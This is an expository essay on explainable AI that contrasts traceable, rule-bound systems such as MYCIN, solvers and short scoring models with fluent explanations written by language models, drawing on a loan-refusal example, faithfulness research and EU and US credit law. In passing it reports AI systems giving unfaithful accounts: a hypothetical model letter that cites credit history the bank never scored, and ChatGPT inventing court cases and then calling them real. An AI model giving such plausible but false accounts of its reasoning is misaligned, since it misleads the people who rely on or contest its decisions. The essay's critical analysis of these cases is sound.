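# Traceable, Bounded Reasoning and Fluent Generation in Explainable AI: Arguments, Experiments and Records of Use

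## Two ways to make an AI system explain itself

Explainable AI is research on how to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system decides. The need is clearest when a decision affects someone who may want to dispute it, such as a borrower, a patient or a defendant. Designers can meet this need in two broad ways. They can build a program that reasons in limited, recorded steps and take the explanation from that record. Or they can let a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, work freely from question to answer and write its explanation as more text.

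### One refused loan

Suppose a bank lends only to people whose yearly income is at least three times the yearly payments on the loan. An applicant earns 30,000 a year and would pay 12,000. The ratio is 2.5, so under the rule the bank must refuse the loan.

A rule-based program divides the applicant's income by her instalments, compares the result with the minimum of 3, and stores each step with its inputs and outcome. From the same rule, it can compute that she would have passed with an income of 36,000 instead of 30,000, with instalments of 10,000 instead of 12,000, or with a change to both, for example to 33,000 and 11,000. Her explanation is a readable printout of these steps and figures.

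A language model with the same rule and the same application may refuse her too. Suppose it writes a letter saying that the bank cannot lend to her at present because of her limited credit history, and that a longer record of regular repayments would strengthen a future application. The letter reads smoothly, but its advice is useless. If she spends two years building up a credit history and reapplies with the same income and instalments, the ratio will still be 2.5.

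The program's reasoning is *traceable*, meaning that the recorded steps are the ones that produced the output, so anyone can inspect and rerun each one. It is also *bounded*, because its designer limited it in advance to stated inputs, operations and kinds of conclusion. The program could not have given her credit history as a reason, because that is not among its inputs. A language model wrote the letter by *fluent generation*, which means producing text with no outside limit on the steps between question and answer. The letter contains *stated reasoning*, the reasons a model writes down, whether or not they produced its answer.

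Two more terms describe the explanations themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on language-processing software, distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the output. The letter is plausible, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it is faithful. The model may have worked out the ratio and then produced a stock phrase for refusals, or its decision may have depended on something in the application that the letter doesn't mention. The program's printout is faithful but may not convince people, since a borrower who has never missed a payment could well think 2.5 is a silly reason. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case when, for example, a judge sees a model's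 prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong decision. If a clerk typed 12,000 instead of the 1,200 on the application, the program would wrongly refuse the loan and accurately record the refusal. But the applicant would see the wrong figure and could object to it. Being able to object is central to *accountability*, which *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) defines as people's ability to examine, justify and contest a decision after the fact. Accountability also depends on *pivotal conditions*, the facts about a case that would reverse the decision if they changed, alone or together. In this example, they are the income and the instalments.

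Traceable and bounded often go together, as in the loan program, but a system can have either property without the other. Take an AI agent, which is a language model equipped with tools such as a web browser and left to pursue a goal. The bank could give the loan file to such an agent and keep a complete *execution trace*, the log of its actions, tool calls and results. An auditor could read every database query and run it again. Yet nobody fixed beforehand what the agent might consult, and it might look up the applicant's neighbourhood or her employer's share price. (The trace also stops at the actions. The computation by which the model chose each search is not in the log.)

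A small opaque classifier is the opposite. It takes a fixed list of numbers from the application, multiplies and adds them using weights it acquired in training, and returns "approve" or "refuse". It is about as bounded as a system can be, but a log of every multiplication would contain nothing that an applicant would recognise as a reason. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) deals with loan classifiers of this kind. Its method only changes the inputs and observes the outputs, so the classifiers remain black boxes even after the explanation.

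A claim that a system is traceable also needs checking. Attention mechanisms, which weight some words of an input more heavily than others, were regarded as a built-in explanation until several papers cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. A program that decides first and fills in a log afterwards would look traceable even though the log doesn't record how it reached the decision.

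### How the text, the chain of thought and the solver come about

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how the trained model generates text. It takes in the tokens so far, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

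*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model's output at each step is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and that picking one is a separate decision. "Predicts the next token" is therefore a slight simplification. The software can always take the most likely token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can produce different answers. Even always taking the most likely token does not guarantee the same text twice on commercial services, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay by the AI company Thinking Machines. If the bank runs the model again, it may not get the same letter, let alone the steps behind it.

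The loop does not require the network to compare 2.5 with 3. The network may do so, since models can do arithmetic, but the word "credit" is likely to follow "because of your limited" whatever the ratio.

Designers can limit the loop from outside. *Constrained decoding* blocks, at each step, every token that would break a required format, so the model can only produce, for example, a form with one field for the ratio and another for the decision. This restricts the output's format but does not by itself ensure that the ratio influenced the decision. If a model answers less accurately because it must use a fixed format, the lost accuracy is called the *format cost*, or "format tax" in some papers.

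A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes out step by step before its answer. For the loan, it might divide 30,000 by 12,000, note that 2.5 is below 3, and refuse the application. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple way to elicit one by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. Developers have since trained models to produce such steps unprompted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these models reasoning systems. Its example is a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. Without a chain of thought, a model answered "a sugar cube" and added three fluent lines on why it fits, though it conceded in one of them that sugar is white. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the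 coffee bean.

One reason to take these steps more seriously than a letter written afterwards is that every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the chain can influence the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. However, the mechanism does not guarantee that the chain will influence the answer. The 2022 paper called the chain an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour but left open how to characterise the computation behind an answer, and later tests have given grounds for doubt. In the riddle, the chain's last comparison is that the pencil and the candle seem to fit well, but the next sentence picks the coffee bean.

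A *solver* works quite differently. It is a program that decides by fixed rules whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. For the loan the conditions are:

- income = 30,000
- instalments = 12,000
- income ≥ 3 × instalments

No assignment of numbers satisfies all of them, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable". Without the condition on income, it reports "satisfiable", with an income of 36,000 or more as a witness. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) treats medical eligibility the same way, so that a patient qualifies if the facts about the patient and the criteria of the trial can all be true together. If the application leaves the instalments blank, the solver can assume any value that works, such as 10,000, and the applicant qualifies on the basis of an assumption. A careful designer has the program list every value it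 assumed.

Letters and application forms must be translated into logic or code before a solver can use them. This translation is called *formalisation*, and an error in it carries through to the decision. If "a thousand a month" becomes instalments = 1,000 a year, the ratio is 30 and the solver approves the loan, reasoning correctly from the wrong figure. In a *solver pipeline*, a language model does the translation and a solver makes the decision.

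### From MYCIN to models that explain themselves

The recorded-steps design is the older one. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infectious diseases, drew its conclusions from several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question the program was asking the doctor. By 1975, Randall Davis had turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

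*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a doctor types WHY at MYCIN's prompt about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists what it has already established (a gram-negative stain, a rod shape, an ability to grow with or without oxygen) and the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves the explanation up one goal, to the identity of the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to move down and see where a finding came from. MYCIN displays Rule 027 as the source of the oxygen finding, and "You said so" with the question number for the stain.

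These replies came from a *history tree*, which the program built as it worked, so nobody had to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. Each node held a goal and a note of how the program had pursued it, by asking the doctor or by trying rules. The tree also recorded why any rule had failed, so a doctor could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus or why it had not used a particular rule.

An early system, MYCIN, also showed the limits of this approach. It could print a rule but did not store the reason the rule held, which the retrospective describes as a serious gap for students who did not already know the medicine. The loan program has the same gap, since its trace contains the number 3 but no argument for it. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) argues that learned rules in general help explain how a system reached a decision but leave the reader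 to work out why.

By the 2010s, many of the strongest systems were classifiers that had no rules to print. Researchers turned to *post-hoc explanation*, an explanation made after the output by a process other than the one that produced it. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier at all. It makes many altered copies of the case, asks the classifier for a verdict on each, and fits a simple model to those verdicts, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Formally, the explanation of a case $x$ is

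$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For a refused loan the output might be a short list in which income counts in favour and instalments count against. What the applicant reads is a description of $g$. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local faithfulness for it, and they concede that where $f$ bends sharply even close to the case, their usual choice of simple model may contain no faithful explanation.

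Counterfactual explanations give a change that would reverse the outcome, without using a simple model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) also uses the example of a loan, which was refused at an income of £30,000 but would have been offered at £45,000. This resembles the pivotal conditions of the rule-based program, but a counterfactual computed from a black box supports fewer conclusions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a woman of 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, who is refused and advised to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed along with her balance, so a complex model may refuse her again. With the three-times rule, anyone can see that more income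 can never hurt an application.

Systems that explain themselves in prose came next. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) had people play the arcade game Frogger and say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a network to turn the game's state and a move into a similar explanation, such as "The path in front of me was clear so it was safe". A separate program made the moves, and it did not reason this way. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales do not expose the system's inner workings and are meant to sound like what a person would say in the same situation.

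In today's language models, the same network both decides and explains, so the explanation can seem closer to the decision than it may be. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates new text, so its explanation is fully post-hoc. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) lists self-explanation among the things that distinguish explanation for generative systems from earlier work, and repeats the description of these models as "fluent but non-factual". Before such systems were common, Doran and colleagues had a category for systems that are opaque but output symbols a user can reason about.

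### What kinds of evidence can settle

For a program with formal rules, designers can sometimes prove that the decision follows from the inputs and that changing the pivotal conditions reverses it. Such a proof does not check whether the case was translated correctly into formal terms. Benchmark experiments, which score systems on questions with known answers, can show whether required structure raises or lowers accuracy, but not whether the stated reasons produced the answer, because a right answer may come with a false explanation.

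To test whether an explanation is faithful, an experimenter changes the fact it cites, or edits the chain of thought, and observes whether the answer changes. If the bank's letter gives a short credit history as the reason for refusal, the experimenter lengthens the history and resubmits the application. A second refusal is strong evidence against that explanation, while an approval on one application is weaker evidence for it, because proof would require a very large number of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks instead of passing or failing a method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

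Training experiments change the model itself. They can show whether its free-form reasoning becomes easier for others to follow and how much accuracy the model loses, but reasoning that is easier to follow isn't necessarily faithful. Studies with people have a similar limitation. They measure whether readers understand a decision or catch its errors, which is often what a bank or a hospital most needs to know, but good scores are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights had any connection with the system's reasoning.

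Records from systems in use can show whether anyone opens the log, whether challenges ever overturn decisions, and what information was missing from the log when something went wrong. They seldom include a comparison group, so it is hard to tell from them alone whether another design would have done better.

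## What explainability and accountability require of a system

The applicant in the loan example could mean any of four things when she asks the bank for an explanation. She might want to know what happened, including which figures the bank used and what it did with them. She might want to know why the rule is right, since the refusal gives no reason for requiring income of three times the instalments rather than twice. She might want to know what would change the outcome. Or she might want to know who is responsible for the decision, including who can correct a wrong figure, defend the rule, and reverse the decision if it was a mistake. An explanation can fully answer one of these questions without addressing the others, and people who disagree about explainable AI often have different questions in mind.

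### What a trace of rules leaves out

William Clancey encountered the difference when he tried to teach with MYCIN. He had joined the project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program intended to train medical students using MYCIN's rules and its existing WHY and HOW commands. The commands helped students surprisingly little. Clancey explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 journal article.

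Clancey's main example is one short rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could tell a doctor what happened by printing this rule and showing where it had applied it. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base contained neither fact. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he had known what every word of the rule meant and still couldn't see why it was correct.

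MYCIN never took the missing steps, so logging more steps would not have closed the gap. Experts often didn't take them either. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, many could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. The intermediate causes are the same from one patient to the next, so a practitioner doesn't need to think about them. Wallis and Shortliffe make a similar point about a MYCIN rule for prescribing carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic. The rule leaves out that the two drugs reinforce each other against a serious infection, a fact an expert knows and a novice may need.

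Some of the program's design was also missing from the trace. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the answer to "why did you ask about alcoholism before steroids?" was often that one rule had a lower number than another. One rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. Its writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, but MYCIN could not distinguish such a condition from a medical finding.

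Clancey describes a small program that supplied some of the missing reasons. It restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more open to infection. The reader had to work out the rest. Such explanations have no natural stopping point (explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to chemical bonding), but Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as why black teeth are undesirable.

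This makes a reason easy to accept even when it is wrong. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has since discredited the explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

By 1993 Clancey saw a justification as a design rationale, a record of how the previous version fell short in use and why its makers changed it, and no longer as objective proof that a rule is correct. He accepted that people can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. For the bank, this would mean keeping a record of who chose the number 3, what losses or complaints led to it, and when someone last reviewed it.

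Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, treats records of this wider kind as the basis of accountability. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), he argues that to trace a system, an organisation must be able to establish how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose. This is a broader meaning of traceability than the one used so far. The loan program meets the narrower definition on its own, but to meet Kroll's, the bank also needs the file on the number 3. The names in that file largely establish who is responsible. Kroll also compares the requirements in policy documents with the tools available to software developers, and finds that the tools do not cover all of them.

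### When a model writes its own reasons

The rule MYCIN printed as an explanation was one it had actually applied. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a case without this link between explanation and computation, in which a developer adds a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation but does not reward agreement with the classifier's computation, so the explanations can become steadily more convincing with no guarantee of faithfulness.

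If plausibility and faithfulness are different, readers' approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that could refute the explanation. It cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that randomising a model's weights leaves the output of some explanation methods unchanged. Such output cannot be about the model, however sensible it looks. A borrower reading the bank's letter has no comparable check, so she can tell that a short credit history is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but not whether it was the reason for refusing hers.

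In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that a language model's account of its own answer is not an explanation of the model at all. When a user asks for the reasons behind an output, the model runs again and predicts another series of tokens that fits the request. A real explanation would have to refer to the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers passing through the network) that led to the output. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may improve the answer but doesn't give the model this access. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the thing they are supposed to explain.

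His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it in legal databases.

The argument relies heavily on the claim that a model has no access to how it reached its answer, and that claim is too strong. When a model continues a conversation, it can draw on intermediate results that the network computed for the earlier text, so it may have some information about how it reached its answer. Reasons written before the answer are also part of the input to the answer, so they differ from a letter written afterwards. A weaker claim still holds and is enough for most purposes. Nothing in the way a model generates text makes it use that information, so a user can't assume that it did. Experiments are needed to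 find out whether models do.

Sarkar also counts LIME among the genuine explanations, although LIME treats the model as a black box. So an explanation can be genuine in his sense without using the model's internals, as long as a separate procedure has derived it from the model's behaviour rather than the model merely writing it.

He doesn't want designers to remove these texts. A chatbot asked to explain itself could state that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against its previous answer, labelled as such, which might prompt the user to think. When a model writes a spreadsheet formula, he thinks explaining the formula is much more useful than explaining the network that produced it. That is reasonable for a formula, since a user can compare the explanation with the formula and run it, but an applicant who is refused a loan has nothing to run.

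### Something to inspect and change

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to the whole idea that an explanation is a fact about a model's interior which someone extracts and displays. In their view people understand a system by using it. They need parts that stay put, that they can see and alter, and whose effects they can predict. Pafla and his co-authors, who work at the University of Waterloo, illustrate this with an imaginary clinic that has to decide whether to fast-track patients with chest pain to a cardiologist. The clinic uses a score:

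$$s(x) = 1.0\,(\text{ECG abnormal}) + 1.0\,(\text{troponin elevated}) + 0.5\,(\text{age} > 65) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, and the clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores at least 2. A nurse enters an abnormal ECG and an age over 65, and the score is 1.5. The patient's test for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when the heart muscle is damaged, is still pending. When the result comes back elevated, she changes one field and the score rises to 2.5. If a physician asks why the patient is now on the fast track, the nurse can answer, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated."

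The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track and gives its reasons fluently. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from elevated to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the fast track. When the nurse later updates the troponin field, the recommendation and the reasons both change, and neither she nor the physician can check the change against a fixed set of factors. With the score, they could have calculated beforehand that the update would change the result by exactly 1.0.

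Pafla and colleagues think the most important question in use is what would change the outcome, and more prose doesn't answer it. They also see little prospect that research on the network's internals will provide an answer for everyday use. In the research they examine from the AI company Anthropic, the method produced interpretable diagrams for only about 35% of prompts, and researchers had to group and label the pieces by hand.

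The argument applies only to language models that people use as open-ended chat. Pafla and colleagues reject the summary "linear good, LLM bad", and think that a large model could meet their standard if its designers gave it an explicit state, such as tool traces or intermediate results that a user can edit. They also wrote the clinic dialogue themselves to illustrate a concept, so it isn't evidence of how often real chatbots answer this way. The score, like MYCIN, lacks a justification for its rules. The nurse can change the age field and see the total fall by 0.5, but the formula doesn't include a reason for 0.5 or for a threshold of 2.

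Another invented scene concerns who answers for a decision. A screen in a waiting room starts calling tickets out of order, from 9 to 31 and then back to 27. An AI assistant displays "Triage override applied" with a list of contributing factors, and the patients go on arguing. A senior clerk then comes out and tells them that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, that ticket 10 will follow, and that anyone whose symptoms get worse should come straight to her desk. The patients sit down again. The assistant's factors may all have been accurate, but the clerk gave the patients a rule they could hold the clinic to and a person to complain to if the clinic broke it.

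### The case for readable reasons

Many of the people who have to act on a system's advice will never inspect a score or a trace, and perhaps they shouldn't have to. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, calling their approach "Explanatory AI". They object to the usual output of explainable AI, where a tool might recommend a change of dose and support it with figures such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. Those figures may suit a developer checking the model, but a nurse wants to know why the change makes sense for this patient. Language models can now explain that in her own language and at her own level, and answer her follow-up questions.

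The group interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care during their shifts, and separately interviewed six AI experts. The staff asked for systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual". They wanted short reasons that referred to the care of the patient in front of them, because people often read only the first sentence on busy shifts. None of them said they wanted to know how an algorithm works.

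They did want help justifying themselves. One said that untrained staff hesitate to document anything, and that tools to help them explain or justify their notes would be extremely useful. Documentation is their evidence in an audit and their defence when something goes wrong. This is the strongest part of the case because it is about accountability and not only comfort. A nurse who follows a recommendation will have to answer for it in terms of wounds and medicines, which even a perfect record of the software's steps wouldn't give her.

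Meske and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the algorithm is the wrong target for such users. Twelve interviews are too few to support so broad a conclusion. The nurses also came through one partner institution, and they were using advice, not disputing a decision against themselves. Someone refused a loan has more reason to care how the algorithm works. The group also designed sample screens, including one that lets a nurse choose between "Help me now" and "Teach me why", but no user or outside expert has evaluated them.

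What sets the proposal apart from a simple plea for friendlier text is the set of limits that its authors put on it. They separate five qualities of an explanation and insist that none can stand in for another. The bank's letter about credit history shows why:

- *Plausibility* is whether the explanation makes sense to its reader, and the letter does.
- *Truthfulness* is whether it is factually correct. The applicant's credit history may really be short.
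- *Domain validity* is agreement with accepted professional knowledge, and lenders do commonly look at credit history.
- *Fidelity* is whether the explanation matches the thing it claims to explain, which here is the bank's rule. The letter fails.
- *Actionability* is whether it supports a responsible decision. The letter fails again, since it sends her off to spend two years on the wrong problem.

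*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* uses the four criteria in its title. Meske and colleagues treat fidelity, truthfulness and domain validity as compulsory, whatever the stakes. An explanation may omit computational steps or minor factors if what remains is true of the system, but it may never give a reason that the system's decision does not support. As the stakes rise, designers may leave out less and must check more, and a system should normally withhold an explanation it can't verify. One of their experts warned that the further an explanation moves from the model's raw numbers, the harder it is to know where the information comes from. They take this to mean that reducing detail must not make an explanation less traceable.

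This works well when a separate system makes the decision. The bank could let a language model write its letters and compare each letter with the loan program's record. But if the same language model both decides and explains, nobody can check the text this way, because there is no readable decision logic to compare it with. So the readable explanation that Meske and colleagues recommend for high-stakes decisions needs to be based on something traceable, or at least something that others can test.

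*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) argues for explanations in the form of a story. Its example is a credit applicant whom a model rated a good risk. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, scored the amount of credit at +0.13, the age of 22 at −0.12, renting at −0.04, the purpose of buying a car at −0.03, and being female at −0.03. A plain description lists these in order of size without stating that a positive score counts towards *bad* risk, so a reader could easily interpret them backwards. The narrative version explains that the amount requested pushed the decision towards bad risk and that the other factors together outweighed it (0.22 to 0.13). This improvement comes entirely from connecting the facts in sentences.

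The narrative also describes the model as starting with the credit amount and then shifting as it considers age and housing, but SHAP scores are added together and have no order in time. It describes renting as softening an "initial financial concern" without explaining why renting should make anyone a better risk. By the standard of Meske and colleagues, the underlying scores don't support the claimed sequence.

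To measure how story-like an explanation is, Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic scores. One of them compares a text with a shuffled version of itself:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the order of the sentences matters, shuffling them should raise perplexity substantially. Shuffling the credit narrative raises it from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative increase (CSR) of 0.52, and shuffling the description raises it from 4.65 to 6.49, a CSR of 0.40. Another score depends on the density of phrases such as "as a result" and "therefore", of which the narrative has one and the description none. Cedro and Martens devised these measures partly because empty, repetitive text scored well on older ones. A well-told story about the wrong factors would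 score as highly on the new measures as one about the right factors, so anyone using them needs a separate test of faithfulness.

### What the law asks for

Lawmakers and courts have had to decide which of these explanations a person can demand. The EU's highest court did so for automated credit checks on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the court, this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

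The court ruled that a company can't comply by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A raw trace is therefore insufficient. A fluent letter is also insufficient if it departs from what the company did, because of the word "actually". The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The loan program can produce such a statement directly from its rule. A lender with an opaque classifier could try to compute one by varying the inputs, so the judgment doesn't oblige anyone to use traceable reasoning, though those who do can comply more easily. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on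 both sides.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Well-written prose cannot replace this record. But the article requires a log of events, not of reasoning, so a system that stored the time, input and output of each decision could meet much of the requirement while remaining a black box.

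Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, such as the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. A trace with good documentation could be enough for a bank's analysts. A fluent account of each decision might help its loan officers but wouldn't show them how often the system is wrong.

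An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed when these duties start for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a report in The National Law Review that month, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The applicant would make this demand to the bank, as the organisation that used the system, and the bank could not send her to its software supplier. This partly settles who is accountable. She needs an explanation in prose she can read, and the bank needs a record from which to write it, particularly if a loan officer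 made the final decision and the question is how much the software's output counted. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right, so for a fully automated refusal she would normally rely on the GDPR.

US law on refused credit is older and more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and because the duty is in the statute, no agency can remove it by withdrawing guidance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. Telling the applicant that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that a lender using a scoring system must draw its reasons only from factors the system actually scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

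These are demands for faithfulness, and meeting them takes very little prose. For the loan in the example, a phrase from the regulation's sample form, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", would be enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The fluent letter about credit history would break the rule because the bank never scored credit history. A lender with a trace can read the reasons from it, but a lender with a complex score has to choose a method for selecting them, such as finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed.

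The commentary requires a lender to state the actual reason even if the applicant will not see its connection with creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can therefore comply in full without explaining what the age of her car has to do with repaying a loan.

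## Arguments for and against limiting how a system may reason

US credit law governs the reasons a lender gives, but the lender may reach its decision with any kind of system. Some researchers want to go further and limit how the system may reason.

### Interpretable models in place of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for such a limit. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the common practice of building a black box first and a second model to explain it afterwards. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

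1. When a decision can cost someone their liberty or their health, the people responsible for it need an explanation they can rely on.
2. A separate explanation of a black box can't match it everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. Where the data come in meaningful columns, such as age or income, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
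4. Designers should therefore build the interpretable model.

An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which. Even an explanation that agrees closely may rely on different information from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

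The claim that explanations can't match the model applies to explanations of the whole model. A statement about a single case can be exactly true without replacing the model. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 36,000, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it. Rudin replies that such statements don't help an official who has information the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission at once in a transparent score.

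Her main evidence on accuracy is a short model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Nobody wrote these rules by hand. An algorithm called CORELS found them by solving a version of this problem:

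$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,f \text{ misclassifies case } i\,] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of logical models and $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of rules in $f$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

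The comparison with COMPAS shows that three rules can match a secret score, but not that they can match a complex one. COMPAS isn't a complicated network. Experts designed it, and Rudin herself notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. She has better evidence from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while the team made much larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the faults they found in the data. She also reports that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she allows that one may exist. Her experience is wide, but it comes mostly from health, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data can go into tables.

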